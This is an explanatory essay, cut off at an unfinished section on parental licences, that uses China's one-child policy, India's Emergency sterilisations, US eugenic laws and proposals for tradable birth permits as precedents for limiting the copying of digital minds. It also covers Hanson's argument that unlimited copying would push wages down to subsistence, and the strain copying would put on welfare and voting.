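# Limits on human reproduction as precedents for limiting the copying of digital minds

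## Why might the copying of digital minds need limits?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have interests that matter morally for its own sake. Since such a mind would be software, anyone with spare hardware could copy it, creating a second running instance that starts out identical and is separate from then on. Some writers expect copies to multiply so fast that wages fall to the cost of running a computer, welfare systems run out of money, and whoever can create the most voters wins elections. Limits on copying are one proposed remedy, but no society has tried them. The closest human precedents are state controls on births, above all China's one-child policy, and proposals to license or ration parenthood.

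Researchers disagree about whether any digital mind exists yet. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls them "largely hypothetical" for now, arguing that today's AI systems could have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the theories' requirements in some way that is hard to see. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, defining a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.

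Much of the writing on copying concerns emulations, digital minds that engineers would make by scanning a human brain and running a model of it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine technicians preserving a brain, slicing it thinly and scanning the slices under microscopes. Software would turn the images into a map of neurons and their connections, and a powerful computer would run this map together with models from neuroscience of how each type of part behaves. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely candidates for experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

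### Hanson's argument about wages

The economist Robin Hanson worked out early what copying would do to a labour market. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines an emulation (which he calls an "upload") who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start from scratch.

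Hanson thinks a digital mind who works as a contract lawyer might well agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends largely on income. The copy can earn a contract lawyer's wage, so she asks whether that wage, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above the minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. Her liking for company and dislike of competition change the figure somewhat, but there will be some lowest expected income at which she still agrees.

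She then keeps agreeing to new copies until the wage has fallen to that figure. Other people's restraint does not help. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware and power for one mind cost 10 dollars a day and contract lawyers earn 200. Lawyer A accepts new copies as long as they will earn at least 100, and lawyer B as long as they will earn at least 30. When the wage reaches 100, A stops, but B's copies keep taking work until it reaches 30. By then most contract lawyers are copies of B, and A must work for 30 or leave the profession. Hanson's argument requires only a few lawyers like B, but enough that they cannot conspire to keep the wage up. Moving to another trade would help only temporarily, because untrained emulations could borrow money to learn any trade whose wage was high enough to repay the loan.

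Hanson acknowledges that early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, that new workers take time to learn a job, and that a family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work. These obstacles would slow the fall in wages more than prevent it.

Hanson describes two limits at which growth in the number of emulations could stop. At the values limit, almost no capable emulation thinks further copies are worth making at the going wage. At the subsistence limit, emulations cannot live on less, because a poorer life would make them so much less productive that they could not afford even that. If people kept the values they have now, growth would reach the values limit first, since few people would agree to work for bare subsistence. But Hanson expects values to shift, because the minds that accept the least would be copied the most, and a copy inherits its original's values far more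 reliably than a child inherits its parents'. Lenders would speed up this shift by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the best credit risks. Selection would not favour copying for its own sake, however, because an emulation that copied itself wildly would become numerous for a while and then lose ground to lineages that invested better. Hanson therefore predicts the loss of "frills" rather than the greatest possible poverty.

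In his later book *The Age of Em*, which calls emulations "ems", Hanson (2016) estimates that once engineers have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to the resulting minds, almost all wages will fall to no more than roughly four times the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. With the invented numbers above, that means at most about 40 dollars a day. Such subsistence wages are typical of a Malthusian outcome, in which population grows faster than wealth until most members earn only enough to stay alive. Thomas Malthus predicted this for humanity in 1798. Hanson observes that most humans before industry lived this way, as almost all animals always have.

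Hanson generally assumes competitive markets and light regulation, so the book describes what happens if nobody limits copying and is poor evidence that nobody could limit it. Hanson is also only modestly confident in the analysis. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that it will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% after accounting for the chance that they fail.

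### Doubling times and hardware

A human child needs nine months in the womb and fifteen to twenty years to mature, and it inherits none of its parents' skills. A copy of a digital mind starts as an adult and can begin copying itself immediately. Bostrom and Yudkowsky estimate that a population of AIs could double in minutes or hours if hardware were not a constraint.

Thirty doublings turn one mind into $2^{30}$ minds, or about 1.07 billion. If digital minds doubled every hour, this would take 30 hours, while a human population that doubled every 25 years would need 750 years for the same growth.

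Population growth lowers wealth per head only if population grows faster than wealth. If wealth doubles every W weeks and population every P weeks, then after t weeks wealth per head is $2^{t/W - t/P}$ times what it was. Suppose that copies double weekly and wealth doubles every four weeks. After four weeks there are sixteen times as many minds and twice as much wealth, so wealth per head is one eighth of what it was. After eight weeks it is one sixty-fourth. In modern human economies, wealth grows faster than population. If population doubles every 25 years and the economy doubles every 15, which is roughly its present rate according to Alexander's review, wealth per head quadruples in 75 years.

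Copies could not keep doubling every hour, though, because hardware would limit their growth. Copying a file takes moments, but a running copy needs a processor, memory and electricity, or else it must share the original's machine. Once copies had filled the idle computers, further growth would depend on how fast factories could build more. Hanson, quoted by Alexander, estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce their own mass in machines. At that rate, thirty doublings would take two and a half to seven and a half years. They could take much longer because chip plants are slow to build, but they would have to take a hundred times as long to match the pace of human reproduction.

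The stock of idle hardware might be large. A report of October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. The estimate doesn't show that those agents would be digital minds, but it suggests how much the number of digital minds could jump at first if software of similar size turned out to have interests of its own. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then to say when the combined capacity of all digital minds for welfare would match that of a billion humans. The median answer was five years after the first digital mind, but respondents disagreed widely, and the mean was 89 years even without the people who answered "never".

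Shiller, by contrast, thinks the most likely limit on the number of digital minds is how many of them people want and feel comfortable with, followed by computing power. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, counting systems by outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. Counting them is awkward, since one model on one cluster of chips might serve as a virtual friend to a hundred different people. If customer demand governs the number, there may be a great many digital minds without runaway growth. Runaway growth needs another motive for copying, such as the profit in Hanson's labour market or the minds' own desire for copies.

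### Reproductive liberty and the duty of support

Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider an emulation that wants to produce the largest possible clan. It copies itself as fast as it can, on hardware that it owns, rents or shares with its copies. Every copy has the same desire and does the same. Before long the clan cannot pay for its electricity or computing.

Copying digital minds can bring two ordinary moral norms into conflict. The first is reproductive liberty, which lets people decide for themselves whether to have children and how many. The second, at least in rich and middle-income countries, is that society provides for children whose parents cannot or will not. Human societies can honour both because even a very large family grows slowly. If a clan of copied emulations outgrows the economy, public support only delays the point at which emulations either die or lose the freedom to copy. Bostrom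 and Yudkowsky conclude that mid-level norms like these depend on facts about human biology and need rethinking where those facts differ.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's non-discrimination principles make it hard for society to justify refusing to support copies. If two beings have the same function and the same conscious experience, differences in what they run on or how they came to exist do not change their moral status. They argue that rejecting the principle about what a mind runs on would be similar to racism. Under these principles, a conscious emulation that cannot pay its power bill would count for as much as a hungry human being.

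The difficulty also affects public finance. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the popular proposal of a tax-funded universal basic income for people who lose their work to AI. If fast-copying minds have at least as strong a claim to this income as humans do, an equal payment must fall below what a human needs, towards the lower amount a digital mind needs.

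Suppose a fund divides a billion dollars a month equally among a million people, so each gets 1,000 dollars. A human needs 500 dollars a month to live, and a digital mind needs 10. One digital mind joins the scheme and begins to copy itself. After twenty doublings there are just over a million digital minds, and the payment has dropped below 500 dollars. Humans with no other income can no longer live on it, but the digital minds can keep multiplying until it reaches 10 dollars, shortly before the twenty-seventh doubling. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient benefits would hurt humans sooner, because the same sum might keep a digital mind alive much longer than a human.

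Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this would take some mixture of two unattractive measures. Society could favour humans over digital minds that have at least equal moral status and greater need, or it could restrict how much digital minds reproduce, which would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans. Voting raises the same problem, because a large enough majority of digital minds would be entitled, on ordinary democratic principles, to control both the payments and property law.

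Unlike these problems, falling wages do not depend on copies having rights. A company that owned a profitable digital worker would have reason to duplicate it whatever it wanted, and even if the worker had no interests.

### Would a Malthusian outcome come about?

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts the Malthusian model for minds that can be copied like software, though he rejects it for biological humans. In his 2016 review of Hanson's book for Econlib, he calls the model "a colossal failure for centuries" when applied to humans, and an excuse for savagery.

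For a few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, and people in richer societies have chosen to have smaller families. China's fertility has fallen steeply too. Hanson accepts this and attributes it to the speed of economic change. Human generations are long, so selection for people who want many children has not had time to catch up with a fast-changing economy. Copying would remove that delay. Emulations might still choose restraint, as people have, but Hanson's case relies entirely on selection. He argues that some emulations will not limit their copying, and that their copies will inherit this trait.

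The writer Wei Dai, replying to a series of Hanson's blog posts, made a list of ways in which such a future might fail to arrive. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* has six:

- A world government or superpower controls population everywhere.
- Defence becomes so strong that single nations can limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out.
- Nations find that wealth and power require a balance between people and machines, and that too many people weaken them.
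- Economic growth turns out to have no ceiling.
- Ideas that draw people away from raising children keep the upper hand over genes.
- Disease, war or some other disaster keeps thinning the population.

Hanson replied in the comments that his claim was mostly about median income. A well-defended country with few people might be rich, but the typical person in the world would still be poor. Dai asked why average income should matter less, since a single rich individual could preserve a great deal.

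Dai's list was mostly about human descendants in general, and not all of its items apply to copies. The one about ideas looks weak, because a copy inherits all of its original's values, so seductive ideas have less opportunity to influence it. World control and strong defence apply well, but they amount to political limits on copying, so they hardly show that limits are unnecessary. The discussion also raised a possibility that Dai credited to Carl Shulman, that specialised AIs that nobody considers sentient might do most of the work, so few beings would exist who could be poor. This possibility deserves more weight now than it did at the time. Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive while other AI was still less than halfway to human ability. Alexander already found that order implausible in 2016, and machine-learning agents are at work today while human emulation remains an idea.

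Such systems could still put pressure on human wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power grows without bound. In this economy, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If an hour of someone's job takes five dollars' worth of computing, no employer will pay that person more than five dollars for it. The mechanism is the same as Hanson's, but it doesn't require emulations. Yet Restrepo finds that human wages end up higher on average than before, even as labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic, but acknowledges that wages rose through two centuries of automation.

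Rapid copying makes workers plentiful, but how poor they become depends on what else is plentiful. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that the amount needed for each job settles at a fixed level. Shulman and Bostrom expect natural resources to run short eventually, and wages could then fall to a machine's subsistence level, too low for a human to live on. The speed of copying does not show which description is better.

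In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a single lineage of AI systems is enough to make everyone else compete for resources, including those who have no interest in reproducing. Once an AI system can replicate itself and bind its descendants to a stable design, and they multiply faster than they die, their numbers grow exponentially. Even if they spread at close to the speed of light and captured nearly all the energy within reach, that energy would be finite. Today's low birth rates could be temporary. Schwitzgebel adds that the competition need not be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

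This argument concerns the very long run and gives no date for when poverty would arrive. It matters for Dai's exits because it implies that restraint by most minds, or in most countries, would not last unless somebody also restrained the exceptions. Hanson makes the related point in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could prevent the low-wage outcome, but only with surveillance that is hard to manage.

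### Would it be bad?

Hanson denies that a large population of low-paid emulations would be miserable. He argues that they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings and need never suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or unexpected death. Most would be copies of people who like hard work. Hanson also considers it reasonable for an emulation to divide its wealth among many copies, preferring many poorer lives to one richer life, much as parents accept the expense of children and give up leisure to have them.

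Alexander is not persuaded, because *Brave New World* also has ample food and full employment, and people value more than material security. His larger worry is that employers who can edit an emulated mind could give it the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or control its reward centre, until it neither has nor wants any thought except of the task in front of it. Such a mind's contentment would be little evidence that its life was good. The same doubt applies to Hanson's milder version, because selecting for minds that accept long hours and low pay would also produce minds that report being happy with them.

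Writers also disagree about whether ending a copy amounts to a death. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations are temporary copies who do a short task and then end, and they regard this as choosing not to remember an afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar practice, in which owners delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, as possibly an enormous number of early deaths. Anyone who thinks it is a serious loss to die young when one could have lived long has a reason to object, even if the copy's short life was pleasant.

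Hanson reassures biological humans that total wealth would rise, so those who owned shares, land or loans to emulations could stop working and grow richer. Caplan complains that the book sidelines the welfare of "biological humans", the creatures its readers actually care about. The complaint has some merit here, because people whose only asset is their ability to work would see that ability lose most of its value and would gain nothing in return. Hanson advises such people to save more and to sell part of their future wages for other assets while there is time. For those who would still lose out, he would have governments tax copies rather than forbid them.

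## What happened when states limited human births?

China has limited births on a larger scale than any other state. Its best-known rule, one child per couple, ran from 1980 to 2015, but the government had already enforced looser limits for most of a decade. In 1971 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to cut population growth from 2.5% a year to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975. Under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", the campaign that followed required women to wait until 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

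Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, give good reasons to doubt some demographers' view that China's campaign to limit births in the 1970s was largely voluntary. Local birth workers kept records of women's contraceptive use and menstrual cycles, some factories had quotas for babies as well as for goods, and officials harassed women who became pregnant without permission until they agreed to an abortion. China's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979, still above the rate of about 2.1 that a population needs to replace itself.

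### Why one child?

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's new leaders wanted income per head to grow as fast as possible, and fewer people would mean more income for each. According to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*, Deng Xiaoping set the linked goals in February 1980 of quadrupling income per head by 2000 and holding the population to 1.2 billion.

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that the scientific case for stopping at one child came from Song Jian, a missile designer. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI Social Sciences, 2010) describes Song as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and a protégé of Mao's science adviser Qian Xuesen. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how he adapted the work of the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, and persuaded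 China's leaders that a one-child rule for nearly everyone was the only solution. Her earlier paper, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), rejects the common American view that the policy simply came out of a repressive communist system, and traces its core ideas to Western science.

Song's group calculated that if Chinese women went on having three children each for a century, the population would reach 4.3 billion by 2080. This takes growth of only about 1.5% a year, because each generation of extra children has children in turn. The group also put China's ideal population for around 2080 at 700 million or less, which the country could reach only if fertility fell to nearly one child per woman. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, point out that the rate of three came from a 1975 survey, and better data later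 put the 1975 figure at about 3.6. By 1979 the true rate had dropped below three, so the projection assumed that a steep decline would stop and slightly reverse.

In an interview with Marketplace (2010), Greenhalgh said that Song had "treated people like missiles", using the same formulas with different inputs. The population data were flimsy, and many rural families found having only one child unthinkable. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the plan, made this objection at key meetings and lost. Liang proposed two children per couple, with late marriage and widely spaced births. In 1985 the demographer John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that this would also have kept China under 1.2 billion people in 2000.

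Some scholars dispute how important Song was. The leadership had begun to consider a one-child rule in 1978, as Whyte and colleagues note, and Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth policy, pushed hard for it. The archived Wikipedia article *One-child policy* reports that Liang, who attended the discussions, disputes Greenhalgh's account, and quotes other scholars who say the idea "came from leaders within the Party". Song probably gave the leaders a scientific argument for a policy they already wanted, and that argument helped to defeat the two-child alternative.

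### Permits, fines and forced operations

The Party announced the policy in an open letter to its members on 25 September 1980, as *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* records. The policy's designers meant it as an emergency measure lasting about 30 years.

Couples in China had to apply for permission to have a child. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) compares the process to getting a driving licence. Officials monitored married women who had no permit, and some urban workplaces made them take regular urine tests. One-child families could receive an allowance, better housing and easier access to schools. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) reports that parents who had an unauthorised child could lose 10 to 20% of their wages for three to fourteen years.

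The government tightened enforcement in 1991 by making local leaders personally responsible for birth targets. An official who missed the target could lose a promotion or a post, even if the local economy was doing well. Fines rose to two or three times the average annual salary in many provinces, and parents who could not pay at once could spread the payments over 7 or 14 years. The film director Zhang Yimou paid more than 1.2 million dollars for two over-quota births.

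The rule had many exceptions. Ethnic minorities had looser limits, and a couple could have a second child if both partners were only children or if their first child was disabled. From the mid-1980s, most rural couples could also have a second child if their first was a girl, which demographers call a "1.5-child" policy. Even so, if everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, almost two-thirds of the population would have had only one child.

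The government relaxed the rural rule after 1983, the harshest year of the policy. In that year's campaign, officials pressed women to have an intrauterine device (IUD) fitted after one birth and couples to accept sterilisation after two. Health ministry statistics for the year record 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million IUD insertions. There had been 7.9 million abortions in 1979, when pressure was already heavy. The totals include operations that people wanted, so they do not show how many were forced. The researcher Steven Mosher, who lived in rural Guangdong in 1979 and 1980, saw officials confine dozens of pregnant women, some for weeks, until they consented to abortions. As late as 2012, officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion when she was seven months pregnant.

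### How many births did the limits prevent?

Fertility hardly fell in the policy's first decade. In Goodkind's series it was 2.2 in 1980, 2.7 in 1985 and 2.2 in 1990, then fell to 1.8 in 1995 and 1.6 in 2000. Other changes hid any effect the policy had. In 1980 the government let people marry younger than the 1970s campaign had allowed, which brought a wave of first births. It was also breaking up the collective farms, whose leaders had been well placed to watch for pregnancies.

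Chinese officials have claimed since 2006 that birth limits prevented 400 million births. The figure is based on a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970, when it fell from 37.0 to 33.4 births per 1,000 people, and extended the line to 1998. The gap between the line and the actual birth rate added up to 338 million births. Officials later raised this to 400 million, and by 2009 they were counting from 1980 instead of 1970, which credited the one-child policy with the decline in births during the 1970s as well.

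Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". They found 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, whose birth rates in 1970 were similar to China's. None had compulsory birth limits, yet their average rate had fallen to 22 births per 1,000 people by 1998, while the official projection for China without limits was still above 28. China's economy then grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further than theirs even without limits. At least 70% of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began.

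Goodkind used the critics' own 16 countries for a calculation the critics had not done. He projected China's 1970 population of 814 million forward using China's death rates and the 16 countries' fertility. By 2015 the projected population was 520 million larger than the real one. The difference was 360 million with Vietnam's fertility and 940 million with India's. A modest gap in fertility produces such large differences because girls who are never born have no children of their own. In the 16-country projection, the absence of these girls accounted for most of the missing births by 2012.

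Goodkind then tried to isolate the effect of the one-child policy. He took the larger population that the 16-country path had produced by 1980 and applied China's actual fertility rates from then on. The result was 122 million more people in 2015 than China actually had, a difference he attributed to the 1970s campaign. He attributed the rest of the 16-country path's excess, about 400 million people, to the one-child era.

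This last step drew the strongest objection. Wang and colleagues reran the projection and could reproduce the 400 million only by assuming that, without the policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. If it had risen to 3.0 instead, the policy's effect by 2015 would shrink to 173 million with the 16 countries as the comparison, or 130 million with Vietnam. They also object that Goodkind compares the one-child policy with no limits, when the realistic alternative was keeping the limits of the 1970s.

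Some rebound does seem likely. In a later paper, *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, Goodkind (2019) argues that women who had put off births in the 1970s would have wanted to catch up, and that parents needed children to support them in old age once the collectives were gone. Here he proposes a rebound to 4.0 children per woman, which gives 305 million in Wang and colleagues' calculation. But a jump of 1.8 in a single year is hard to believe.

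The two sides also disagree about which country China most resembles. Goodkind prefers Vietnam, which has a similar culture and political system and had a two-child policy with much lighter fines. When income per head passed 3,000 dollars, fertility was 1.9 in Vietnam and 1.5 in China. Wang and colleagues reply that by 2015 China was more than three times as rich as Vietnam and far more urban. They think Thailand is a closer match. Its fertility followed nearly the same path as China's from the mid-1980s, without coercion.

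To avoid leaving this choice to researchers, Gietel-Basten and colleagues had an algorithm build a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries that matched China's fertility, income, schooling and life expectancy before each policy began. They then compared the real and synthetic countries after each policy started. They estimated that the 1970s campaign reduced the population by 85 million by the end of that decade, but that the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect.

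The researchers still used their own judgement to choose which variables the algorithm would match. They dropped 123 countries because of missing data, and those countries had higher fertility on average than the 63 they compared with China. South Korea made up 75% of the synthetic China for the one-child period, and Goodkind objects that South Korea's economy was developing perhaps faster than any other in the world. He also cites research that parents had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children where fines were twice as high, which is hard to explain if the policy had no effect.

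| Comparison case | Limits measured | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| China's 1950–1970 trend, extended (official study) | All limits, 1970–1998 | 338 million births |
| Vietnam (Goodkind) | All limits, 1970–2015 | 360 million people |
| 16 countries (Goodkind) | All limits, 1970–2015 | 520 million people |
| India (Goodkind) | All limits, 1970–2015 | 940 million people |
| 16 countries, fertility of 4.6 in 1980 (Goodkind) | One-child era, to 2015 | 400 million people |
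| 16 countries, fertility of 3.0 in 1980 (Wang and colleagues) | One-child era, to 2015 | 173 million people |
| Vietnam, fertility of 3.0 in 1980 (Wang and colleagues) | One-child era, to 2015 | 130 million people |
| Mostly South Korea and Thailand (Gietel-Basten and colleagues) | One-child era, to 2015 | No significant effect |

The argument became bitter, and Wang and Cai asked the journal *Demography* to withdraw Goodkind's 2017 paper or publish its reviews, according to MCLC's *Analysis of one-child policy sparks uproar*. In the same report, Hania Zlotnik, a former head of the United Nations Population Division, says that all long-term projections for China are highly uncertain. Still, most of these researchers agree that compulsion in the 1970s cut births sharply. The further effect of the one-child limit could be anything from very little to a couple of hundred million people. The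 official figure of 400 million is far too high for the one-child limit alone.

### Missing girls, unregistered children and ageing

About 103 to 107 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. In the figures Goodkind uses, China's ratio rose from 107 in 1980 to 110 in 1990 and almost 117 in 2010. Many parents wanted a son, and the limits gave them fewer chances to have one. Some used ultrasound to learn the sex of a fetus and aborted girls. Others abandoned their daughters, and foreign families later adopted about 120,000 children from Chinese orphanages. The policy was not the only cause, since South Korea also had a large surplus of newborn boys around 1990 without any birth quota. China's ratio had fallen to 111.5 by 2025, according to *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

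Children born outside the quota could also lack legal standing. Every Chinese citizen needs a household registration, or *hukou*, and local officials often refused one to a child whose parents had not paid the fine. According to *Navigating identity*, a paper on Chinese women who grew up in adoptive families, a child without registration could not use public health care, attend a state school or, later, register a marriage. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without registration, many of them over-quota children. The State Council did not order local governments to register them all until the end of 2015, after the one-child policy had ended. Hidden children also made the birth statistics unreliable, which is one reason demographers still argue about the policy's effect.

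People aged 65 and over made up 15.9% of China's population at the end of 2025, almost as many as the 16.4% who were 15 or younger. The one-child policy is only partly responsible, because fertility had already fallen sharply in the 1970s and people now live longer. But the policy created millions of families in which one child has two ageing parents to support, and it left parents whose only child died with no child to support them.

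### From limits to subsidies

The government began to relax the limit in 2013, when it allowed a second child if either parent was an only child. It announced a two-child limit for everyone in October 2015 and a three-child limit in 2021, when it also abolished the fines. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* compares China with another synthetic control and estimates that its birth rate from 2011 to 2020 was 1.16 per 1,000 people higher than it would otherwise have been. That is roughly 1.6 million extra births a year, but the birth rate was soon falling again.

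Zeng and Hesketh (2016), in *The effects of China's universal two-child policy*, expected China's population to peak at 1.45 billion in 2029 under the two-child policy, or at 1.4 billion in 2023 if China had kept the one-child policy. The population was 1.405 billion at the end of 2025 and already shrinking, which is close to their forecast for the one-child policy.

Since 2025 China's central government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, but births have not recovered. They fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 9.02 million in 2023, then rose to 9.54 million in 2024, a Year of the Dragon, which many families consider lucky. The latest official count, in Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026), is 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025. The 2025 figure is weak evidence of the subsidy's effect, because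 parents had already conceived that year's babies when the government announced the payments in July.

In *Fertility in China*, Basten and Jiang (2015) doubted that many people wanted more children than the limits allowed, and later events have supported their view. Goodkind suggests that two decades of harsh penalties led parents to want small families. His critics give more weight to rising incomes, education and city life, which have also led to very low fertility in the rest of East Asia.

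### India and the United States

India's government ran a mass sterilisation campaign during the Emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, led it. States gave their employees quotas of people to bring in for sterilisation and withheld pay from those who fell short, and some officials made a sterilisation certificate a condition for housing or licences. The Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the Emergency, counted 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice that year's target. It also recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. Indian voters, unlike the Chinese, could remove the government responsible, and Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, partly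 because of anger at the campaign. Fewer than a million people had the operation in the following year.

American states used sterilisation to choose who could have children. A Virginia law of 1924 allowed institutions to sterilise inmates they judged to have hereditary mental defects, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the operation to compulsory vaccination and wrote of Carrie Buck's family that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had done normally at school, that she said her pregnancy resulted from rape, and that her own lawyer had worked with the law's supporters. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) the Court struck down a law for sterilising people convicted of three felonies. The law covered chicken thieves but exempted embezzlers, and the Court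 held that this denied equal protection of the law. It called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", but it did not overrule *Buck*. Over the century, states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, and Virginia kept its own until 1974.

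## How would licences, quotas and bonds for reproduction work?

American academics were debating how to limit births well before China adopted its one-child rule. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that some limit was unavoidable, and the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in births. In 1980 the philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed licensing parents. Several rules that writers now suggest for digital minds closely resemble these ideas.

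### Free breeding and the welfare state

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from the extra grazing. So each herdsman keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin applied the same reasoning to children. If families had only their own resources to live on, he argued, having too many children would bring its own punishment and the public would have no reason to interfere. But a welfare state supports every child from common funds, so parents can pass on much of the cost. Hardin took the welfare state as settled and concluded that people would have to give up the freedom to breed.

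A basic income that digital minds could claim would resemble a shared pasture, where a herder who adds an animal keeps the gain but spreads the loss across everyone. If a fund splits a fixed billion dollars a month equally among a million people, one extra copy receives almost 1,000 dollars a month and reduces everyone else's monthly payment by a tenth of a cent.

Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would work. People who responded to them would have fewer children than people who ignored them, and after enough generations few would have that kind of conscience. Hanson later made the same argument about emulations that choose not to copy themselves. Hardin preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning laws or taxes that most people accept.

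Hardin's argument has not fitted human behaviour well. Most rich countries with generous welfare states now have too few births to replace their populations, partly because raising children still takes parents' time and sets back their careers. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom also described villages that had looked after shared pastures for centuries under their own rules, and Hardin later accepted that his argument applied to commons that nobody manages. His defenders can reply, as Hanson does, that selection for large families is slow among humans but would be fast among copies.

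### Tradable birth permits

*Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes a scheme that Boulding proposed in 1964. Every girl approaching adulthood would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population level. The unit would be the "deci-child", so she would start with 22 units and need ten for each legal birth. A woman who wanted two children could sell her two spare units. A woman who wanted three would need eight more units, which she could buy from four women who stopped at two children.

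Boulding thought tradable permits to have children would combine the least social control with the most individual freedom, since the state would fix only the total number of births. He also expected them to reduce inequality, because the rich would spend their money on children and the poor would earn money by having fewer. If permits became very expensive, he wanted the government to give grants to people who deserved children but could not afford a permit. He admitted that the proposal mostly amused people.

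Other writers proposed changes to the scheme. In 1975 David Heer pointed out that the certificates would fix births per woman, while population also depends on deaths and migration. He proposed that the government buy certificates on the market, partly to make up for unlicensed births, and that a mother whose child died before 18 receive enough certificates to have another. Herman Daly wanted to let people leave their certificates to others in a will. The philosopher Patrick Suppes preferred to give each person one birthright, so that a couple could have two children without buying anything, and noted that this was more liberal than China's rule.

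The main objection is that poor people would sell their permits to rich people. Gadoury-Sansfaçon (2026), in *Critique des droits négociables de procréation*, imagines a woman who receives one and a half permits and cannot afford the other half she needs for a second child. A poorer woman might sell all her permits, although she wants a child, because she has no other way to meet her needs, and it would be hard to call that free consent. Gadoury-Sansfaçon also sees a form of eugenics in a market that leads poor people to have fewer children and lets rich people have more.

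In de la Croix and Gosseries's economic model, tradable permits to have children could move money from poor families to rich ones or from rich to poor, depending on the price of a permit. In the model, as in many countries, less skilled parents have more children than skilled ones. Suppose every family receives permits for two children, and poor families want three while rich families want one. If permits are cheap, poor families buy them from rich ones and inequality gets worse. If permits are expensive enough, poor families stop at one child and sell their spare permit.

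The philosopher Greg Bognar used this result in a 2019 defence of the permits. According to Gadoury-Sansfaçon, Bognar also argues that people tend to want smaller families as they grow richer, that governments could buy permits for the poor, and that children born to better-off parents get a better start. Gadoury-Sansfaçon replies that a single payment does little about the causes of poverty, and that Bognar measures a good life by money. The payment also leaves open whether the poor consent, because in this model they gain money only when the price leads them to have fewer children than they wanted. Having governments buy permits for them would help more, but would cost the public most when permits were scarce.

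### Licences for parents

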